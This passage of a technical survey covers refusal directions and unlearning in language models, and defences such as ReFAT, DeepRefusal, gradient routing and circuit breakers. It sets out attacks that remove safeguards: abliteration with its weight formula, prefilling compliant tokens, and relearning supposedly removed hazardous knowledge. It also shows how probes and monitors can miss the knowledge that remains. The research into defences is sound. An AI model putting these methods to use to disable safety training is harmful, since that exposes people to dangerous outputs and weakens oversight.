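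This roughly fits the idea that shared openings concentrate refusal, since a model that reasons first often begins its answers to harmful and harmless requests in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't suit Llama well, because after reasoning training Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning.

### Layers and components

Nguyen and colleagues patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones to find out which layers cause refusal. Late layers had the largest effects in every trained model. They then patched the MLP blocks and the leading attention heads one at a time within each model's five most important layers. An effect of +1 means the patch alone removes the model's whole preference for refusing, and a negative effect means the component normally works against refusal.

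| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | Even across heads and MLP blocks | Late MLP blocks, which support refusal |
| Reasoning | MLP block in layer 31 (+0.90) | MLP blocks in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | MLP block in layer 31 (−0.36) |
| Preference | Spread over several MLP blocks | Even across heads and MLP blocks | MLP block in layer 32 (+0.48) |

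Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning training produces a distinct kind of circuit in which MLP blocks dominate. The evidence comes from Llama and Gemma, because MLP blocks dominate in Qwen regardless of training. Even in those two models, the strongest block supports refusal in Llama but opposes it in Gemma. The effect of architecture is at least as clear, since after the same imitation training, a single head had the largest effect in Llama and no component stood out in Gemma. A map of important components from one of these models would be a poor guide to another, even if both refuse the same requests.

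The ranking of components was fairly stable under resampled prompts in most models, but it was unstable in Gemma after imitation and preference training, which would be expected if many components have similar effects. The researchers trained only one model for each combination, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

### Why no method met all three aims

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal to be spread over many components, so that no single failure would disable it. They also wanted developers to be able to strengthen refusal without harming the model's general ability, and to correct it by changing a small part of the model. They tested the last two aims by steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's activations.

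Steering destroyed Llama's general ability. After imitation training, the model answered 35.5% of a set of knowledge questions correctly without steering, 16.5% with mild steering and 0% with stronger steering. In the imitation-trained Qwen, strong steering at the layers where the direction is largest reduced the attack success rate from 33% to 6%, but also reduced knowledge accuracy from 59% to 30%. Steering at the later layers that cause refusal left accuracy intact but reduced the attack success rate only from 31% to 20%.

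Gemma came closest to meeting the aims. After reasoning training, steering cut the rate of successful attacks from 36% to 17% with almost no loss of accuracy. But a few MLP blocks had most of the effect on refusal in that model, and its written reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive. After preference training, refusal was spread evenly, and steering away from it reduced the refusal of harmless requests from 32% to 20%. However, that steering changed whole layers, and steering a single head instead slightly increased these refusals. Steering one head also barely helped the imitation-trained Gemma, and in Llama it produced broken text.

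Two of the aims conflict almost by definition, because refusal that can be corrected by changing one component depends heavily on that component and so can't also be kept going by many others. Condensed circuits involve a similar trade-off. Keeping general ability doesn't conflict with the other two aims in this way, and Gemma mostly kept it under steering. These three methods fell short in the nine trained models, but other methods might not.

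### Refusal after further fine-tuning

A refusal direction can change again when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model for other tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in turn on programming, German summaries and science questions. Without precautions, both models answered more harmful requests than before. The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into each stage and trained the model either to imitate the written answers, most of which were refusals, or to reproduce the original model's output scores on those examples.

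Training Mistral to imitate the written answers cut the success rate of harmful requests by 51 percentage points, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 53 points. Training it to reproduce the original scores changed both rates by only about 5 points and kept the refusal direction closer to the original. Because the model whose direction changed more also refused more, similarity to the original direction would have been a misleading measure of safety.

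Llama fit the single-direction account even less well. After training on the written answers, it kept refusing most harmful requests even when the researchers removed the direction they had extracted from the updated model. Some defences train models to resist this removal, but the researchers hadn't done so. Refusal may have spread over several directions, or it may depend on a single one that they missed because they extracted the direction at the same layer and token every time, and it is easier to find at another layer.

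## Training refusal to survive removal of its direction

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal direction permanently. If *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, the attacker replaces each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*)

The component can then no longer write along *r*. This attack is called abliteration. Two studies from 2025 tested kinds of training that might prevent it by spreading refusal over more directions, and got opposite results.

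### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, argued that removing the refusal direction works because models' refusals are short and formulaic. They had GPT-4o write longer answers to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each answer gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains why the request is unethical. They fine-tuned three chat models on these examples and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

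The next table compares the original models with those trained on extended refusals. Each pair of figures shows the results before and after abliteration. Refusal is the share of 550 harmful questions that the model refused, and knowledge is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Refusal | Coherent answers | Knowledge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100% / 20.7% | 100% / 100% | 47.5% / 46.8% | 14.1 / 18.5 |
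| Llama-2-7B, extended | 100% / 92.7% | 100% / 89.1% | 46.4% / 41.8% | 16.7 / 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% / 15.1% | 100% / 100% | 65.6% / 64.0% | 21.6 / 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended | 100% / 90.9% | 100% / 98.7% | 65.0% / 64.5% | 23.7 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% / 13.6% | 100% / 100% | 60.9% / 59.6% | 24.1 / 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended | 100% / 96.7% | 100% / 96.2% | 59.6% / 54.4% | 26.7 / 49.5 |

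Removing the refusal direction reduced refusal by about 80 percentage points in the original models and by at most 9.1 points in the models trained on extended refusals. This difference may be due to the refusals' varied openings rather than their length. Each extended refusal starts with an overview of its topic, so the opening words vary, and Labunets found that varied openings can weaken the attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test short refusals with varied openings, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

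### Spread out or poorly estimated

Abliteration damaged general ability more in two of the extended models than in their originals. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become intertwined with the model's general functions. They also tried many candidate directions, and those that reduced refusal more tended to reduce knowledge more. But Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit this account well. Its extended version's knowledge score fell by only half a point, less than the original's, and the model still refused 90.9% of the questions.

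Another possibility is that refusal still depends on one direction and the attack removed the wrong one. The researchers estimated the directions afresh in each model and chose the most damaging one, so the estimate wasn't out of date, but they used only activations on the prompt. A model that has learned to write an overview first may not compute the refusal until it has written some of the answer, and those activations would then give a poor estimate. The researchers also discarded any direction whose removal left fewer than 70% of answers coherent, which could have excluded the most effective ones.

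The loss of general ability doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because removing a badly estimated direction could also damage something useful. Better tests would remove several directions together, search directly for the direction that matters most, or use one taken from another model. Experiments on other defences have used all three and show that the direction estimated from a model itself can be misleading.

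### Perturbing layer 4

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Let *f* be the layers up to the disturbance and *g* the layers after it. Training looks for the weights that

minimise Σ max loss( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *y* ), where the maximum is over all δ no longer than ε

For each prompt *x* with desired answer *y*, training first searches for the small vector δ that most increases the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss with δ still applied.

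In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected this noise to spread out the representation of refusal. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two other versions, one trained with disturbances at layer 4 and the other with disturbances to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In each model, they subtracted the activations on 100 harmless prompts from those on 100 harmful ones, pair by pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the differences. They also removed refusal directions taken from different models and counted refusals on 520 harmful prompts.

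| | Original | Embedding-trained | Latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in first component | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Variance in second component | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Refusal without the model's own direction | 20% | 38% | 17% |
| Refusal without the original model's direction | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Refusal without the latent-trained model's direction | 11% | 14% | 17% |

So the differences became more concentrated after latent training, mainly because the second component grew. The behaviour didn't move between layers, since layer 14 remained the most effective place to attack in all three models. (This test can't detect movement between components in the same layer.)

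Abbas and colleagues conclude that the latent-trained model is more vulnerable to its own direction than the other two models are to theirs. But it differs from the original model by only 3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on which direction the attacker uses. The latent-trained model's direction did the most damage in all three models. The latent-trained model refused most often when attacked with that direction, so its concentrated variance didn't make it the easiest to break.

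A model can appear to resist the removal of its refusal direction because that direction was poorly estimated. The embedding-trained model refused 38% of the prompts with its own direction removed, nearly twice the original model's rate, but only 14% with the latent-trained model's direction removed instead. Most of its apparent resistance came from testing it with a less effective direction. The extended-refusal models might also resist less if tested with directions from other models, which Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try.

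### Removing the direction during training

A more direct defence is to remove the refusal direction while teaching the model to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced this method, known as ReFAT. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak all push a model's activations away from refusal along this direction, and that restoring the lost part made the jailbreaks largely ineffective. Removing the direction is therefore a cheap imitation of an attack. Their loss has three terms:

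loss = −*p* · log π(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed)
− (1 − *p*) · log π(refusal | harmful prompt)
− log π(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

Here *p* is the probability of removing the direction, and π is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts because the weights keep changing.

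With the direction removed at test time, Llama-3-8B answered 53% of harmful requests before this training and 10% afterwards. The rate fell from 86% to 21% for Mistral-7B and from 93% to 19% for Gemma-7B. Training Llama on the same data without removing the direction left its rate at 51%. In a few sample answers with the direction removed, the trained Llama still began in a friendly, compliant tone, then refused in the next sentence. This suggests that it no longer needed to open with a refusal, though Yu and colleagues tested its behaviour and not where the new refusal came from.

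### Signs that refusal changed direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, estimated the direction only once, before training. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with probability *p*, then each token within those layers with probability *p*, and removes the direction from the selected activations. With *p* = 0.5, this affects about a quarter of all activations. DeepRefusal also trains the model to switch to refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

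Trying several values of *p* on Llama-3-8B gave the clearest evidence of how refusal adapts. The first two rows show the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the researchers removed the original refusal direction or one re-estimated after training.

| *p* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original direction removed | 77% | 57% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| New direction removed | 78% | 80% | 74% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
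| Harmless requests refused | 20% | 22% | 24% | 29% | 41% | 50% |

At *p* = 0.3, removing the original direction had little effect, but removing the new one still disabled most refusals. Refusal had evidently moved to another direction without spreading out, so an evaluator who tested only the old direction would have thought the model was safe. At *p* = 0.5, removing either direction no longer worked as an attack, although the model refused harmless requests more often. In Llama-2-7B, refusal still depended partly on a new direction at *p* = 0.5. Attacks that removed the original direction succeeded 0% of the time, while those that removed the new one succeeded 37% of the time.

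Xie and colleagues also estimated the direction repeatedly during training, as ReFAT does. Removing a new direction after training let 76% of harmful requests through, far more than Yu and colleagues reported for the same model. Xie and colleagues say the repeated estimates were unstable. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results, so ReFAT's original figures warrant some caution.

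### Ten directions at once

Coalson and Hong wanted refusal to survive the removal of several directions at once. They found a direction that controls refusal, trained the model to refuse with that direction removed, and repeated the process ten times. Each round also removed every direction found in earlier rounds. For comparison, they trained a second version in which each round removed only the latest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones.

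In both versions of Llama-3-8B, five of the ten directions could each make the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests when added to its activations. But after all ten directions were removed, only 1% of harmful requests succeeded in the first version, compared with 97% in the second. The second version's directions could each cause refusal but didn't work as independent backups, so counting the directions that can cause a behaviour doesn't show how well the behaviour will survive their removal.

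The 1% figure overstates the first version's safety, because an attacker can search for an eleventh direction. Coalson and Hong searched for one by taking the usual difference between average activations, and separately by using gradients to optimise a direction so that adding it causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal. On the finished Llama-3-8B, removing the difference of averages let through 0% of harmful requests, while removing the optimised direction let through 17%, more than removing the ten old directions together. In three other models, neither method let through more than 1.5%.

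In the same comparison on DeepRefusal with Llama-3-8B, removing the difference of averages let through 16% of harmful requests, and removing the optimised direction let through 37.5%. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0% and 22%. This is direct evidence that a difference of averages can miss a direction on which refusal still depends, as it may have done in the extended-refusal results. But optimisation doesn't always find a direction whose removal weakens refusal more. Against a later form of latent adversarial training in Llama-3-8B, removing the difference of averages let through 51.5%, and removing the optimised direction let through 23.5%.

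Refusal that is spread over multiple directions can still depend on the start of the answer. When Coalson and Hong wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, their trained Llama-3-8B went on to give a harmful answer in 84% to 88% of cases. The rate was at most 5.5% in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models trained the same way.

### Three measures of concentration

If variance share and stable rank are computed from the same matrix, without first subtracting the average, stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share. On that assumption, Abbas and colleagues' shares correspond to stable ranks of about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 for the embedding-trained one and 1.9 for the latent-trained one. Because stable rank depends only on the first component's share, it barely reflects the main effect of latent training, the growth of the second component from 5% to 20%.

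Subtracting the average shift before computing the stable rank can remove refusal from the result. Suppose that every harmful prompt shifts the activations by 3 units along the refusal direction, and by +1 or −1, equally often, along an unrelated direction such as the topic. The squared singular values are in the ratio 9 to 1, so refusal accounts for 90% of the total and the stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.1. Subtracting the average first removes the constant 3, which leaves the topic with 100% of the variance. The stable rank falls to 1, so the shifts look even more concentrated, but along a direction unrelated to refusal.

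Ablation instead measures whether the behaviour depends on a direction. Labunets found that ablation and stable rank often agree. Across nine sets of harmful prompts run through the same model, removing the refusal direction tended to have less effect when the stable rank was higher. But the two measures disagreed across the training stages of OLMo-2 1B. The stable ranks after supervised fine-tuning largely matched those after later stages, even though refusal depended more on the direction in the later stages.

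A behaviour can also be spread out by one measure and concentrated by another. In the Llama model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to reason before refusing, the refusal direction grew gradually across the layers, but a single MLP block had by far the largest effect when patched.

The distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is an even less reliable guide to refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that their models resist abliteration because it reduces this distance less than in the original models. But after abliteration, the original Llama-2-7B had a distance of 83 and refused 21% of harmful questions, while the extended version had a distance of only 61 and refused 93%. The scale of the activations may differ between the two, but a large distance clearly doesn't ensure refusal. A monitor may therefore still be able to detect harmful prompts easily from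 the activations of a model that has stopped refusing them.

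## Unlearning, pruning and the return of removed knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, rather than just disable its refusals as abliteration does, so that even someone who has the weights can't get a dangerous answer. Developers choose a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the forget set badly. A common alternative, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, so that later layers receive little usable information.

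Either method can reduce a model to guessing on questions about the forgotten subject. But the knowledge may still be in the weights and only be prevented from affecting the answer, much as GPT-2 could still produce toxic text after DPO.

### What relearning can prove

One way to test whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge is to retrain it on the forgotten subject. The natural comparison is a model pretrained from scratch on data without the forget set (data filtering). If the unlearned model learns the subject with far less retraining than the filtered one, it probably still had much of the knowledge.

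In 2024 Deeb and Roger introduced a stricter test. They split the facts a model was meant to forget into two groups, chosen so that neither can be inferred from the other, such as the dates of unrelated events. An attacker retrains the unlearned model on the first group and tests it on the second. The model can't have learned the second group from the retraining, so any of those facts it recovers must have survived the unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge with this test.

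Slow recovery proves much less than fast recovery, because a model's relearning speed can change while its knowledge and outputs stay the same. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by rescaling attention weights. An attention head computes where to attend from the dot products of query and key vectors. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves every dot product the same. But a step of gradient descent then has α² times its original effect on the keys and 1/α² times its original effect on the queries. With α = 8, those factors are 64 and 1/64.

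Rosati and colleagues tried this on two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data with hazardous biology filtered out. After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 60% of held-out questions correctly and the filtered one 45%. Rescaling the filtered model before training raised its score to 54%. On the training questions, rescaling closed the gap completely. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. This goes further than their held-out results support, since a gap of 6 points remained across three runs. They used plain gradient descent, and rescaling may affect other training algorithms differently.

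The amount of retraining needed to recover removed knowledge is comparable across methods only under the same attack, and a weak attack can make any method look good. For this reason, *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, tunes the attacker's learning rate before measuring how much retraining the attacker needs.

### Pruning the neurons that carry a concept

The most direct way to target a location is to delete it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to mark the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their activation differed between place names and other words. Then they set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

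The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked names that are correct with the share of names the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

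After pruning, DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two epochs of retraining. The speed of this recovery doesn't show that knowledge survived the pruning, because the model had originally needed only three epochs to learn the task and was retrained on the same labelled examples.

After pruning and retraining, the place-name concept shifted towards earlier layers in DistilBERT and DistilGPT2. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the place-name neurons fell from 22%, the largest of any layer, to 9%, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and the second-to-last layer became the most important. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. Its place-name neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers, and the biggest change was in the last layer, whose share rose from under 1% to 11%.

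The pruning itself made a shift to earlier layers more likely, because it removed the most neurons from the layers where the concept was strongest. Lo and colleagues adjusted their counts for the number of surviving neurons in each layer, but the late layers still had fewer neurons left that could come to represent the concept. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove half of a model's neurons, so it may not cause a similar shift.

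The ranking also measures which neurons respond to place names, and the model may rely on different neurons to find those names. In DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons did far less damage than deleting random ones, so the relocation results for that model are weak evidence of where it computes the task. The DistilBERT result is stronger because pruning did disable the model, but Lo and colleagues did not report a comparison with random pruning for it.

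All three models are small and old. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and labels text instead of generating it. The experiment shows that a concept can return in other neurons after its original neurons are removed. It doesn't establish how often this happens in a model a thousand times larger, or whether a specific dangerous fact returns in the same way as a broad category like place names.

The neurons that took over had often responded to related concepts before. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and later responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again too. A monitor attached to the original neurons could detect nothing while the model marked place names nearly as well as before. Searching for the new neurons would help, but a monitor built on them might raise false alarms because they also respond to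 their old concepts.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

A developer can restrict training to selected components instead of deleting them. Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't help to decide where to edit it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues replied that whether this helps depends on the method used to find the location.

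The usual methods for locating knowledge in a model, such as causal tracing, involve patching components and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this favours components that turn an already retrieved fact into an answer. If training changes only those components, the fact is still available to any other component that can read it.

They looked instead for the layers where the fact first appears. They fitted probes to each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. The probes' accuracy at identifying an athlete's sport rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so the researchers took the MLP blocks in those layers to be where the model looks up the sport.

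In one experiment, researchers trained different parts of the model to forget that basketball players play basketball. They then tested it on the players in the original format and with multiple-choice questions listing four sports, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Parts trained | Correct, original format | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0% | 11% |
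| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Components chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0% | 77% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLP blocks | 0% | 28% |
| The whole model | 0% | 20% |

When the researchers trained the parts of the model selected by attribution patching, it seemed to have forgotten every player until they changed the format of the question. Training the fact-lookup blocks worked in both formats, and training the whole model worked only slightly less well in both.

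For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues edited the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained it on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had edited the components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they had edited the fact-lookup blocks. However, editing the whole model, all the MLP blocks or random components gave results comparable to editing the fact-lookup blocks.

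The test was informative only on this task. When all the forgotten athletes played the same sport, every edited model relearned everything, because the answer for half of the athletes revealed the answer for the rest. On a more varied set of facts, no model regained more than 7%, regardless of where the researchers had edited it.

These results support Hase and colleagues as much as they contradict them. Choosing components by their effect on the output was often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes much worse. *Navigating by Old Maps* ranked components in a similar way, which may also be why targeting the ones it located gained only about two points on biology knowledge. The lookup method clearly did better than output-based methods, and its advantage over training without locating components first was largest in multiple-choice tests of edited facts. It also required manual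 analysis, which differed between the two datasets.

A monitor's ability to detect knowledge that an edit was meant to remove depends on the layer it reads. Guo and colleagues fitted new probes on athletes whose sport they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes in early layers still identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. A monitor that checked only the answer, or only the edited late components, would have missed this remaining knowledge. After edits to the fact-lookup blocks, the probes identified the original sport much less often, although in Gemma-2-9B some edits made without first localising the knowledge did about as well.

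### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues explain the return of removed knowledge by the directions along which unlearning changes the activations, regardless of which heads or MLP blocks produce them. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. These directions are called principal components, although "component" usually means a head or MLP block in this report. The first few, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and the rest are minor components.

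For each direction *v* they measured how much of the change relearning reversed:

recovery = [ (*h*(unlearned) − *h*(relearned)) · *v* ] / [ (*h*(unlearned) − *h*(original)) · *v* ]

If the activation along *v* is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery is (2 − 9) / (2 − 10), or about 0.88. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along minor components.

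Their explanation is that dominant components carry features shared by many texts, so almost any text on the subject pushes them back in the same direction. Minor components carry details specific to individual texts, whose pushes tend to cancel out. For small changes to the weights, they derive

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ² · *T*)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant component, which gives a recovery of 95%. A minor component with a hundredth of the variance would recover by only 3% in the same number of steps. The formula assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

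Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the dominant part of each activation *h* before computing the unlearning loss:

*P*(*h*) = *h* − Σ (*h* · *v*ₖ) *v*ₖ, summed over the average direction and the top components

The loss then rewards changes to what is left, which shifts more of the unlearning onto the minor components. Developers can add this step to existing methods such as MLP Breaking, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). MLP Breaking trains each MLP block's output on the forget set to be perpendicular to its original output. CIR filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. SAM favours weights where small changes do little to undo the unlearning.

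The table uses Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on 80% of the facts and tests it on the other 20%. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining. Random guessing would score about 25% on the cybersecurity and biology questions.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% / 55.8% | 29.9% / 58.8% | 27.0% / 51.5% |
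| With minor components | 26.0% / 52.0% | 29.1% / 57.5% | 29.0% / 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% / 37.2% | 22.1% / 29.7% | 32.7% / 39.4% |
| With CIR and minor components | 25.9% / 31.6% | 22.8% / 26.4% | 25.9% / 30.9% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% / 28.5% | 25.9% / 31.4% | 26.6% / 36.9% |

Targeting minor components helped only a little by itself. Most of the resistance came from CIR, and adding the new method lowered accuracy after relearning by a further 3 to 9 points. SAM did better on cybersecurity and worse on the other two. The differences are uncertain because the test sets are small (about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions) and because Xiao and colleagues used relearning accuracy to choose how many components to remove.

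Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was about 37%, the same as with CIR alone. They also tried a stronger attack, in which someone with a copy of the original model trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. This brought a model unlearned by gradient ascent back to 59% on cybersecurity, but the model with CIR and minor components reached only 29%.

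Xiao and colleagues did not test monitors, but if their account is right, a probe that reads a dominant direction would probably be a poor guide to what a model knows after unlearning. Ordinary unlearning would change the probe's reading sharply, even though a little retraining can restore both the reading and the knowledge. After unlearning that targets the minor components, the probe might still detect the subject of a prompt although the model could no longer answer the question.

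### Choosing the location during pretraining

The methods described so far have to find the knowledge before removing it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that instead controls where the model stores it. During pretraining, the method masks the gradients so that text on a chosen subject mainly updates a designated part of the network. Afterwards, the developer deletes that part.

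Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only these parts. For some articles on other subjects, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the parameters as usual.

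They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had trained normally on all of Wikipedia.

| How the model lost its biology | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

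The model trained with gradient masking resisted relearning seven times as long as the RMU model and about as long as a model that had never seen the articles. Part of this could be because the masked model was slightly weaker overall, as it also did worse on other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned similarly in the later stages.

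Filtering the data alone would leave in any relevant text that the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues propose that once the reserved part of the network has begun to handle a subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject also uses and updates that part, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. They call this absorption. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" came to align with that entry too.

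Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew as much Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that number. A smaller share escaped in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

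Cloud and colleagues' own comparison with RMU was less favourable to gradient routing. When every forget-set story had a label, gradient routing resisted retraining no better than RMU after they corrected for its general loss of performance, but it did better when some labels were missing. The difference from the Wikipedia result could be due to the improved masking, the data or the retraining, which used only 64 stories.

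In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP block for each sensitive subject, including virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer can switch a subject on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With a module removed, the model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and substantially better than one that underwent unlearning after pretraining. But the attacker had only about half a million tokens, far fewer than in the Wikipedia experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect more retraining to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

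The idea also works with fine-tuning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes behaviour into adapters added to a frozen pretrained model, using models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised training.

Knowing where a capability is located is useful for monitoring as well as for deletion. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in the reserved part as a sign that the model is using the capability. This monitor doesn't require anyone to find where the capability is computed, but absorption can make the reserved part respond to harmless related subjects, as happened with "California" and its neighbours. The separation may also be incomplete by design. In Roland and colleagues' experiments with real data, text on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half the time.

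Later fine-tuning without masks could build the capability anywhere in the network. If the developer has already deleted the reserved part, a monitor there has no input and would raise no alert even while an attacker retrained the model on the removed subject.

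## Circuit-breaker training

In circuit-breaker training, the developer picks a few layers and trains the model so that its activations there become useless for continuing a harmful text. This doesn't require finding the attention heads or MLP blocks that produce harmful answers. The name refers to the electrical safety device that cuts the current when something goes wrong, not to the circuits that interpretability researchers map.

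*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit-breaker training as an alternative to refusal training. A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer if an attacker bypasses the refusal. Circuit-breaker training is meant to disrupt the internal state that goes with writing such an answer, so it should work however the attacker produced that state.

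### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3-8B, examples of refusals.

A model that already refuses harmful requests would mostly respond to the circuit breaker set by preparing to refuse, which is the wrong state to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contain the harmful answer without the request. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

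During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. Call the original model's activation at a chosen layer *h* and the trained model's activation *h*′. On harmful text, training minimises

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = (*h* · *h*′) / (|*h*| |*h*′|)

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On the retain set, training minimises the distance between them:

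retain loss = |*h* − *h*′|

The balance between the two losses changes over the *T* steps of training. At step *t*,

total loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) · retain loss

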